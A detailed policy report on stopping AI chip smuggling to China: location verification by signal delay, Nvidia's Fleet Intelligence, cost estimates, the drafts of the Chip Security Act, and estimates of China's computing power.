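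Some researchers propose making the chip slow down or stop working if it can't verify its location. That would directly pressure users in China, but a network fault could also shut down an honest customer's data centre. The working document would allow such measures only after thorough testing.

### The H100 prototype and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 with a prototype that Avellar and Grunewald call "rudimentary". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the prototype used servers rented from Google. The demonstration shows that an existing chip can take part in the exchange without new hardware, but not how many false alarms a worldwide system would produce.

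In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated similar software, which is optional and estimates a chip's location from communication delays with its servers. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, the software could indicate which country a chip was operating in. Nvidia described the product as a way for data centres to monitor the health and inventory of their chips. The service, called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026.

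Customers install a small program on their servers that sends data on temperature, power use, faults and configuration to a cloud service managed by Nvidia. The program can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia publishes its source code. Nvidia's technical post on the release describes daily attestation checks and a display of chips grouped by the site where the customer enrolled them, but it doesn't mention measuring delay. Attestation proves that a chip is genuine, but a location entered by the customer is weak evidence of where it is, so the tool's value against smuggling depends on whether Nvidia's servers also time the replies.

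Attestation also works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, although the service can monitor Hoppers. By Epoch AI's estimate, most of the chips smuggled in 2024 were Hoppers. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* offers a possible substitute for chips that can't attest, which is to identify each one from small physical differences in its hardware. This method gives weaker guarantees than a cryptographic key. In the paper's tests, the distance limit was 79 km for a B200 in an area with many landmarks and 298 km for an older V100 with fewer nearby.

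For most of 2026, use of Nvidia's monitoring software was voluntary, and Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was therefore unlikely to do much against smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites an early November Bloomberg report that Nvidia had begun to require the software of Southeast Asian cloud providers that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November, the day before Jensen Huang's closed-door questioning in the House, Nvidia extended the requirement to some specialised AI cloud providers elsewhere outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that these companies will use the software to show their chips' identity and location in Commerce Department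 audits. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery.

Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 processors. Even if all of them were Blackwells, they would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, roughly 1% of the world total implied by Epoch's figures for the end of 2025. Nvidia's count also doesn't show who has enrolled, and a cloud company with nothing to hide is more likely to volunteer than a shell company in Bangkok.

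The new requirement could change that, but much depends on details Nvidia had not announced. Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how the audits would verify location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no penalties for companies that refuse.

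It is also unclear how much Nvidia can see. The data goes to a service that Nvidia runs, and Jacobs infers that the company could notice chips in forbidden regions. But TechCrunch, as quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, reported that the tool gives no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled stock by itself. Both accounts could be right if the data sits on Nvidia's servers but customers control who sees it. An auditor would then need the customer's cooperation, as well as sales records to notice chips the customer had never enrolled.

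In a case that surfaced the same day, the server builder Gigabyte said that servers with Blackwell chips reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. If that customer had never installed the software, Fleet Intelligence would have collected no data from the chips. Only someone comparing Gigabyte's deliveries with the list of enrolled chips could have seen that these were missing from the list.

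### What it would cost

The published estimates range from under $1 million for several years to $12.5 million a year, mainly because they assume different networks of landmarks.

The 2024 IAPS study expected the whole system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It put each landmark at $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to maintain. For 50 landmarks over three years, this gives

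50 × ($1,500 + 3 × $2,000) = $375,000 at the low end, and

50 × ($3,000 + 3 × $6,500) = $1,125,000 at the high end.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. According to Transformer, this range assumes 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. That is two to ten times as many servers as in the 50-landmark example, and each costs roughly 4 to 12 times as much to run. The larger network would locate chips more precisely, but a few dozen landmarks may be enough to show that a chip in most other countries is not in China.

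The two estimates are easy to confuse because both include the phrase "under $1 million". In the 2024 study it covers the entire system, but Avellar and Grunewald use it only for developing the chip's firmware and count the landmarks separately.

Neither figure is large compared with the price of the chips, but signal checks aren't always cheaper than inspections. A landmark network costs about the same however many chips it serves, while the cost of inspections grows with the number of chips. Grunewald and Aarne estimate that private audits cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips. At that price, a network costing $12.5 million a year is cheaper than audits only above 5 million chips, and one costing $2.5 million is cheaper only above 1 million. If audits cost five times as much, the $12.5 million network would break even at 1 million chips.

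Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded in September 2026 that signal checks were the cheapest way to verify location, according to an MIT Technology Review article relayed by Infobae. The other options under discussion were site inspections and sworn statements from companies. It is plausible that signal checks cost less than inspections once enough chips are in use. It is more surprising that they cost less than sworn statements, which cost almost nothing to sign, unless the comparison includes the cost of checking the statements.

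The landmark estimates also leave out the cost of investigating alarms. If 1,000 alarms a year each led to a $3,000 inspection, the inspections would cost $3 million, more than the cheaper landmark network. A system with many false alarms could therefore cost much more than its servers.

### Can a smuggler fake the reply?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group that opposes a mandate, argues that delay-based methods are complex and often unreliable for finding precise locations. The criticism is fair for position estimates, but showing that a chip in Johor is not in Hainan doesn't require a precise location.

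Deliberate deception is a more serious concern. IAPS worries about dark fibre, private cable that avoids the congestion of the public internet. Replies sent over it arrive sooner than ordinary traffic, so a system that estimates distance from typical delays could place a chip closer than it is. Dark fibre can't defeat a limit based on the speed of light, because light travels no faster in a private cable, and a reply from Hainan to Singapore would still take 20 ms.

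Radio and laser links could exceed that limit, because light travels about 50% faster through air than through fibre. The operator can allow for this by using the speed of light in a vacuum. The slowest acceptable reply in Singapore would then fall from 20 ms to about 13 ms, which should still be enough for most chips nearby. However, the circle of possible locations for a given delay would be wider. In the Tokyo example its radius would grow from 933 km to about 1,400 km, which reaches Shanghai, so Tokyo would need a closer landmark.

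More precise timing wouldn't help if someone extracted a chip's key or took control of a landmark. A computer in Malaysia that held the key could answer in place of a chip in China. Manufacturers would have to protect the keys, and operators could keep landmarks out of China and compare results from several.

Researchers disagree about how much protection this check provides. IAPS expects motivated and sophisticated adversaries to find ways around it, and compares it to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness "high", the same as an on-site inspection. Both views are expert judgements, and IAPS's more cautious one seems safer until skilled attackers have tried to break a working system.

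The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that even an imperfect check would deter large projects, which would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This is convincing if each chip has to be attacked separately, but less so if the weakness is in the software, because an attacker could then exploit one flaw on every chip of the same model.

### Chips in boxes and chips offline

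A chip can't respond to a location check until someone has installed it and connected it to a network. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method therefore can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. On most known smuggling routes, diversion happens in this period, since smugglers usually send servers on to China soon after the first delivery.

A deadline for the first reply would partly solve this. It would reveal within weeks that the chips had never started work at the declared site, though it wouldn't stop the shipment. In the Super Micro case, purchases allegedly continued for two years, so a warning after the first few shipments could have prevented most of the losses. If a shell company places one big order and disappears, the warning would come too late to save the chips, though it might help identify the seller's mistake.

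Some legitimate data centres also keep their machines off the internet for security, and smugglers could claim to be among them. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory checks, says in *The Chip Security Act* that such sites could use inspections or certification instead. These exceptions would need close attention, because a smuggler would choose the weakest option.

Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using a chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that a server in Singapore may belong to an American cloud company or to a Chinese shell company training its own models.

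### Backdoors and kill switches

The same group warns that hackers could exploit the verification software to find chips in military systems or to shut them down. The group cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A researcher found a serious flaw in the chip the following year, and hardly anyone adopted the device.

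China's top cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States access to its systems, according to TRT World. Nvidia denied that they could. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company's August 2025 statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". If Nvidia's customers around the world distrust its chips, some may eventually buy from Huawei instead.

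Supporters reply that a location check needs neither feature. The chip signs a number, which does not let the landmark read the owner's data or switch anything off. The Clipper chip, by contrast, was designed to let the government read private messages. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that verification "doesn't really add a new attack surface", but that geofencing, which restricts a chip outside an approved area, could create new vulnerabilities.

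Burga's distinction is sound, but his first claim goes slightly too far. Any program that communicates over a network can contain mistakes, and a list of where the world's AI chips are would itself be worth stealing. Open source code and a program that can only read data reduce the risk but don't remove it. Customers may also wonder whether location checks will lead to further controls. Representative Bill Foster, who supports the checks, plans to propose that advanced chips verify a licence before they run, which is much closer to the kill switch that Nvidia rejects.

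Verification could also help American exporters. If the government could see that chips stayed where they were supposed to, it would have less reason to restrict sales to entire countries such as Malaysia. Honest buyers there may rather have their chips answer a few messages a day than wait for a licence.

### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, used this phrase in March 2026 to oppose mandatory checks. "Untested" is partly right, because the H100 prototype was a small demonstration and no one has publicly shown that Fleet Intelligence can catch a diverted chip. The association and other industry groups had asked in July 2025 for a full technical review before any legislation.

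The claim that location verification is infeasible is harder to defend, because the CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based verification is "technically feasible to develop". Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that they could do it, though they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

Estimates of the time needed also differ because they assume different designs. Critics cited by Transformer say major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, while IAPS estimates that a software-based system could take as little as six months. The shorter estimate is more relevant for chips that already contain the necessary keys. It would not cover the time needed to build landmarks near every border or to learn how often chips fail the test when they are where their owners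 say they are. The industry could start measuring that failure rate with the 100,000 processors already enrolled.

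## Writing chip security into law

Nvidia's tracking requirement for foreign cloud companies is company policy, which Nvidia can drop at any time. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make the Commerce Department require some kind of check on advanced AI chips sent abroad, whoever designed them. Its sponsors have rewritten it several times since May 2025, mostly in ways that give Commerce and the industry more flexibility. In early December 2026, congressional negotiators reportedly agreed to include it in the annual defence bill.

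### From location verification to a choice of checks

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with the Democrat Bill Foster and six other members. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate companion, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill.

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) covered BIS's export classes for advanced AI chips (3A090 and 3A001.z) and for computers containing them (4A090 and 4A003.z). It would have given Commerce 180 days to require that each product be "outfitted" with location verification before export.

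Two months later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) revised the bill. It changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which lets audits count even though they aren't installed on the chip. It also listed examples of acceptable mechanisms: on-site audits, certifications by American companies, signal checks against a landmark server, and anything else that Commerce finds can establish a chip's location with confidence.

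The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version with such a list on 26 March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes and criticises its main provisions, but disclaims any legal expertise. In late June Huizenga softened the bill again and offered it as an amendment to the House's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Lawmakers circulated further revisions in November, so the final defence bill may differ from the June text.

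| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the check must show | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern | As in March |
| Permitted checks | Any mechanism that verifies location | Audits, certifications, signal checks and others | As in March, and Commerce may vary them by region and party |
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
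| What companies must report | Credible information about diversion or tampering | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, and signs of tampering | As in March, but only if Commerce decides to require it |
| Deadline for studying better checks | One year | Two years | Two years, then annually for three |
| If Commerce finds better checks appropriate | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |

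The original bill required checks to establish a chip's location, whereas the revised requirement is only to detect diversion to China. This suits signal checks, which can often prove that a chip is not in China without establishing exactly where it is. But the narrower requirement would miss some transfers to Chinese companies. If a buyer in Malaysia passed its chips to a Chinese company's data centre in Thailand, a check for diversion to China would find nothing wrong.

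The later drafts also exempt chips that are not meant for AI data centres, which spares makers of gaming hardware. In the July 2025 version, this exemption depended only on how a company marketed a product. The June 2026 version applies the rule to products "designed or marketed" for these data centres, so a company can't escape it by changing its advertising.

None of the versions clearly requires checks on chips already abroad, unless someone re-exports or transfers them. The drafts allow Commerce to verify the location of chips exported earlier, but don't require it to. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, argues that a firmware update could make it possible to locate those chips too.

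### What Commerce would decide

Under the June revision, Commerce would choose which checks are good enough. This is practical because signal checks should work well in Johor but hardly at all in Hanoi or Taipei, which are too close to China. Commerce could require inspections in those two cities and signal checks elsewhere. It could also accept a certification from an American cloud company that runs its own data centre, but demand more from a new reseller in Bangkok.

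Certification is the easiest of the listed options to abuse. The June revision calls it "attestation", but it means a company's statement that it can account for its chips, not a cryptographic proof by the chip. An American company may certify only chips that it continuously controls, operates, repairs and disposes of, so Super Micro could not have certified the servers it sold to Company-1. However, the revision also lets Commerce accept statements from any other entity it considers reliable, and its literal wording doesn't require those entities to control the chips. If Company-1 was the Thai firm that Bloomberg named, Commerce might have considered it reliable enough in 2024.

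Members of Congress have some reason to doubt that Commerce would use this freedom well. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on 19 November. By 11 May Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then. These approvals were legal and did not involve smuggling, but the same department would decide which checks a buyer has to accept.

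The wording has also become easier for Commerce to satisfy. The March version required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". In June this became "to the extent consistent with" recommendations that Commerce itself must send to Congress within 210 days, so Commerce could reduce what it has to require by recommending less. It could also waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

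Every version of the bill lets Commerce choose whether to keep a record of where chips are, although random inspections depend on one. Rehman argues that Congress should make the record compulsory, partly because governments could later use it to verify a treaty on AI. The later drafts widen Commerce's power to collect the data. The May 2025 version let it demand information only from companies with a licence or other authorisation, while the June version covers anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing the chips. If Commerce does keep a record, including resellers would make it much more useful against shell companies.

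### Periodic audits

The bill's list begins with "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a company that knows when the auditors are coming can move anything incriminating beforehand. The Super Micro case supports this, since the defendants allegedly prepared their dummy servers before the Commerce Department's visit.

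A schedule lets data-centre staff plan for escorting visitors and sometimes taking machines out of service. A fixed interval also guarantees that every site gets a visit eventually, which purely random selection does not.

"Periodic" does not rule out surprise visits. Commerce could require two audits a year on dates the company doesn't know, with a random sample of chips checked at each, or it could accept an annual appointment at which the customer presents an inventory. Adding "including unannounced audits" to the definition would make clear that surprise visits are allowed, at no cost to the government. Without those words, a data centre can object to surprise visits by arguing that Congress asked only for regular ones.

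### One year instead of 180 days

If the president signs the defence bill in late December 2026, Commerce will have until late December 2027 to require the first checks. Under the original deadline it would have had until late June. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 was 280,000 smuggled chips, and at that rate the extra 185 days correspond to

280,000 × 185 / 365 ≈ 142,000 chips.

No check would stop all of these, but one that stopped a quarter would keep about 35,000 chips out of China.

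The longer deadline gives Commerce time to consult companies and learn how often honest customers fail the checks. Even one year is tight for the procedure in the June revision. Commerce would send its recommendations to Congress by day 210, propose regulations by day 270 and issue the final rule by day 365. That leaves 95 days to collect and consider public comments and rewrite the rule. The original 180-day deadline would have passed before the recommendations were due.

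Rehman notes that the deadlines are maximums and wants the public to press Commerce to act sooner. Commerce could require a simple check early for high-risk destinations and extend it later. But it could also miss the deadlines, and the June text sets no penalty for that.

Commerce may require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. This protects companies from having to invent something within a year, but it also gives them an argument against any method that researchers perfect in 2027. Because Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence before the bill passed, companies should find it harder to argue that software checks were infeasible on that date.

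Commerce would not require better techniques until the second stage. In the March version, it has two years to study improvements and up to two more to require them, so they might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. The original bill allowed three years in total and obliged Commerce to require any improvements it found appropriate.

### When a company has to report

The original duty to report applied once a company obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. This would have produced few false alarms, but a seller that never checked on its chips would have had nothing to report. The duty also covered only companies with a licence or other authorisation, and in 2025 many sales to Southeast Asia needed no licence.

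Under the March version, a company must instead report when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to China, after a reasonable time to repair the fault. It would therefore have to report a server that never comes online, even if nobody had evidence of smuggling. This is an improvement for cases like Company-1's.

It would also produce many reports about honest customers whose chips fail the check for ordinary reasons. BIS could make the reports manageable by letting companies submit them in batches. The "reasonable time" for repairs also needs a limit, because a smuggler can fly servers out of Malaysia in a few days.

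The June revision weakens the duty by saying that the final rule "may" include a reporting requirement, where the March version said it must. If Commerce left the requirement out, a company could carry out the checks, find that a thousand chips had disappeared and have no duty under this law to tell anyone. This is probably the June change most worth reversing, since the checks are of little use to investigators who never hear the results.

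### No duty to disable diverted chips

Supporters of the bill have long complained that opponents misdescribe it as a demand for kill switches, which would let someone turn a chip off remotely. They are right about the first requirement, which only ever concerned location. But the May 2025 text also required Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, a category that would have included kill switches, and to mandate any methods it found appropriate.

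The July 2025 redraft removed this study and added a clause stating that the act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing. The clause remained in June 2026. It addresses the objection that foreign customers would distrust hardware that the US government or a hacker could switch off.

The act would do nothing directly about a chip that has already reached China. Commerce might learn that 5,000 servers were running in Shanghai, stop sales to the company that bought them and help prosecutors charge its managers, but the servers would keep training models. The act would deter a buyer that needs new chips every year much more effectively than a shell company that planned only one large purchase, because the shell company would lose nothing if future deliveries stopped.

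The clause also does not forbid kill switches. Read literally, it only prevents the act from being used as a basis for requiring one, and the June text does not change Commerce's other enforcement powers. A customer who wants a guarantee against kill switches would need a stronger clause or a promise from the manufacturer.

The same part of the June text excludes any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. This makes the one-year deadline more realistic and lets existing chip designs qualify, but it also gives up, at least in the first stage, protections that software can't match. The Foundation for American Innovation acknowledges that a tamper-proof mechanism inside the chip would be harder to fool, though developing one would take considerable research.

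### Ten staff and $12 million

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten full-time employees to carry out the committee's version of the bill, at an average cost of $240,000 a year each. That comes to $2.4 million a year, or $12 million over 2026 to 2031. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

The ten staff would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress. This seems too few if Commerce chooses demanding checks. Grunewald and Aarne thought supervising private auditors alone would take 6 to 14 staff, and somebody would also have to follow up reports of missing chips. The estimate of ten fits a light version of the law, in which companies do most of the checking and BIS reads what they send.

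The budget office also concluded that the cost to the private sector would stay below $214 million a year, the threshold at which federal law treats a mandate as expensive. That conclusion covers only the cost of supplying information that companies without a licence probably have already. It leaves out the cost of new licence conditions, including the security checks, because exporters already need a licence for these chips and the budget office therefore did not count new conditions as a mandate.

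The checks themselves may still cost relatively little. At five times Grunewald and Aarne's price, auditing 10 million chips would cost $125 million a year, and the highest estimate for a network of landmark servers is $12.5 million. Neither figure includes losses from delayed sales or from customers who buy elsewhere, which the industry says worry it most.

### Supporters and opponents

Huizenga presents the bill as a way to spread good security practice and, in Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*, links it to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Mast argues in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country that exports advanced chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military. Both men accept that exports will continue. The bill also asks Commerce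 to recommend looser controls for countries where chips carry approved checks, which gives buyers there a reason to cooperate.

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes mandatory checks as untested and possibly infeasible. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues more broadly in Townhall, a conservative outlet, against attaching any chip controls to the defence bill. In 1998 he voted for a defence bill that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the rules. Tiahrt fears that chip buyers will similarly turn to Huawei. He wants enforcement to focus on prohibited buyers and the middlemen who supply them.

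The satellite case is a good warning against writing detailed restrictions into a statute, because an agency can't correct them when they fail. It applies less well to the Chip Security Act than to a fixed ban on sales, because the Act leaves the details to Commerce and includes a waiver. Tiahrt's evidence about Huawei is ambiguous. The company shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, but Beijing's own restrictions on Nvidia's H20 and H200 also pushed Chinese buyers toward Huawei. Investigators can't concentrate on middlemen they don't know about, and the checks are meant to solve that problem.

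Nvidia objected mainly to backdoors and kill switches, and the redrafts have largely resolved its objection to kill switches. Nvidia's new tracking rule may also prepare the company for the law. On 4 December 2026 Eastland described the bill for Bloomberg as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". Fleet Intelligence might qualify as inventory monitoring even if it never measures signal delay. In that case the law would change little for the cloud companies that Nvidia already requires to use it, and most of the benefit would come from extending the requirement to customers who buy through server builders and resellers.

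Companies that sell shipment trackers could also gain a market, because the bill's definition includes physical security mechanisms. A tracker could follow chips in transit, when signal checks can't work. But smugglers may discard it with the packaging, so Commerce would have reason to accept trackers only alongside a check after delivery.

### The other bills in the defence package

Sponsors want to attach their proposals to the annual defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for half a century, while most separate bills never get a vote. Huizenga had drafted an amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), to attach the Chip Security Act to the previous year's defence bill, but it did not become law then.

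The better-known failure that year was the GAIN AI Act. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wanted Nvidia and its rivals to offer AI chips to American companies before selling them to China. Eastland reports that Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove the act from the defence bill. The House then passed the compromise version of that bill by 312 to 112 on 10 December 2025, according to Roll Call's *House votes overwhelmingly to pass compromise NDAA* (2025). At the hearing a year later, Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million on lobbying against his bill. Jensen Huang had just told senators that the best chips should go to American companies, and he said he did not recall calling the bill "detrimental".

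Two other bills accompany the Chip Security Act in the 2027 package. Banks's new bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, and it includes provisions against remote access. Blackwells are already barred, so the immediate effect on sales would be small, but the administration could no longer lift the ban by changing its own policy. The bill's ban does not appear to cover the less powerful H200.

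Accounts differ on how long the ban would last. Eastland says at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the version that circulated in November as permanent. An 18-month ban starting in late December 2026 would end in June 2028, while President Trump was still in office, so his administration might be able to approve sales after that. A permanent ban would bind his successors until Congress repealed it.

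The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies over tighter limits on what companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan can sell to China. The administration would then have to impose the controls on foreign companies itself. An earlier draft would have banned these companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current one lets them do so with American permission. ASML has a financial stake in the wording because it expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. If the act slowed Chinese chip production, it could raise demand for smuggled Nvidia chips, which would make the checks in the Chip Security Act more important.

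### Where the bills stood on 4 December 2026

The Chip Security Act passed committee with broad support from both parties. The committee took it up a week after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment, which added urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Bloomberg Government describes a voice vote, while Ripon Advance reports a count of 42 to 0.

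The defence bill moved more slowly. The House passed its version on 22 July by only 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The Senate's version had stalled by then, Breaking Defense reported in *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). Congressional leaders therefore had to negotiate a joint text at the end of the year, which gave the sponsors of the chip bills another chance.

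Huang resigned on 12 November in a scandal over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its directors. According to Lau and colleagues, the episode added momentum to the push for tighter controls. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill.

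Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Eastland's account comes from unnamed people familiar with the talks, who also said the three bills had changed very little.

As of 4 December, the negotiators had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. The White House could still ask for changes, and the removal of the GAIN AI Act a year earlier shows that such requests can succeed. If the bills are dropped from the package, they will expire when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under Democratic majorities in both chambers. If they stay in and Trump signs the package, the Chip Security Act will become law, but exporters may not have to carry out new checks until Commerce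 writes the rule, which could take up to a year.

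## Deciding how much research priority smuggling deserves

Commerce could take until late 2027 to write the rule that the Chip Security Act would require, but researchers and funders have to decide sooner how much effort smuggling deserves relative to other problems in compute governance. The case for a high priority depends on four premises: that computing power still limits what AI developers can do, that smuggled chips are a large share of China's supply, that enforcement can cut this share at an acceptable cost, and that Chinese developers could not replace the lost chips from other sources. The last premise is the hardest to defend, although the November 2026 rule on remote access has made it more plausible.

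### Whether chips are still the bottleneck

Feith (2026) argued to the Senate Banking Committee that computing power is likely to decide the competition between the United States and China. Developers with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. The Republican chairs of two House committees took a similar view after a classified briefing in April (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). They credited export controls with strengthening the American lead and accused China of getting around them through smuggling, remote access and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. But both chairs favour tighter controls, and outsiders can't examine what they were told.

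The behaviour of Chinese buyers is better evidence. In the two resale deals with known prices, they paid markups of 28% and 106% for servers that Nvidia will not service, which makes little sense for a company that already has enough chips. Demand for legal chips was also large. Companies asked for permission to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If these were all H200-class chips, they would have nearly tripled the computing power inside China. Real demand was probably lower, because companies that expect a partial refusal have reason to request more than they need.

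Beijing's restrictions on imports of the H20 and H200 are evidence against the premise, because the Chinese government was apparently willing to give up computing power in the short run, presumably to protect its own chipmakers. Distillation also weakens the premise. It can give a developer some of the benefit of an expensive training run with far fewer chips, though it helps less with running a finished model for millions of users. Chip supply therefore probably limits how widely Chinese companies can deploy AI more than how closely they can follow the best American models.

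### A third, a quarter or a sixth of the supply

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total computing power at the end of 2025, based on its median of 660,000 smuggled H100e. It also says the known cases, 282,000 H100e, equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. That implies about 1.15 million H100e from legal purchases and domestic production, which makes the total 1.8 million and the smuggled share 36%. The share would be 20% at the low end of Epoch's interval and 58% at the high end.

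ChinaTalk gives a lower share, partly because it counts computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Source | H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

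Smuggled chips account for 16% of this total, but 25% of the computing power physically in China. Combining Epoch's smuggling estimate with ChinaTalk's figures for the other sources raises these shares to 22% and 33%.

Whether to count rented chips in the total depends on the question. They belong in an estimate of what a Chinese company can train this year, but not in an estimate of what China would have in a crisis, when the US government could press foreign data centres to cut off Chinese customers. The Chinese armed forces would also have good reason not to run sensitive work on servers in Malaysia.

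The smuggled share of computing power inside China also depends on how chips are counted. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e because the chip is slow at arithmetic. But the H20 has so much memory bandwidth that ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running models. If each H20 counted as one H100, the smuggled share would fall from 25% to 15%, so smuggled chips matter more for training than for serving users. Nobody outside China has thoroughly tested whether Chinese chips perform as advertised. If they delivered half their rated speed, the smuggled share would rise from 25% to 33%.

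The 2.8 million total has some independent support. A second ChinaTalk author, Nick Corvino, worked backwards from the needs of Chinese AI models and reached nearly the same number before the two compared results. A reader of the article also pointed to a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops at 16-bit precision, so this would equal 1.6 million H100e, close to both estimates for chips inside China. If the official figure is for 8-bit precision, it would equal only 800,000. Neither check measures how much of the total was smuggled, and an official count may leave out smuggled chips.

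Both published shares describe the stock built up over several years. A forecast attributed to Erich Grunewald puts smuggled chips at about 10% of the computing power China acquires in 2026, which is compatible with their making up a third of the existing stock. If the stock of 1.8 million H100e doubled during 2026, 10% of the new supply would be 180,000 H100e. That would be well below Epoch's estimate of 480,000 for 2025, but plausible in a year when prosecutors broke up the largest known scheme and Washington licensed H200s.

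### How much delay perfect enforcement would buy

One way to judge the size of the problem is to ask how long China would need to make up for the lost chips. Suppose that its stock doubles every year and that a third of it disappears. The remaining two thirds must grow by half to reach the old level, which takes

log₂(1.5) ≈ 0.585 years, or about seven months.

If smuggling accounted for a tenth of that share, about 3% of the stock, the same calculation would give 18 days. If the stock grew by 50% a year instead of doubling, replacing a lost third would take exactly a year.

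Better algorithms can offset the loss too. Suppose that developers need only a third as much computing power each year to reach the same result. Efficiency gains alone would then make up for the missing third in

ln(1.5) / ln(3) ≈ 0.37 years, or about four and a half months.

In practice the chip stock would grow while the algorithms improved. Doubling the stock and tripling algorithmic efficiency each year multiplies effective computing power by six, so the loss would set a developer back by ln(1.5) / ln(6) years, or 2.7 months.

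| Smuggled share of the stock | Basis | Delay from chip growth alone | Delay with efficiency gains as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | A tenth of Epoch's share | 0.6 months | 0.2 months |
| 16% | ChinaTalk, with remote access | 3.0 months | 1.2 months |
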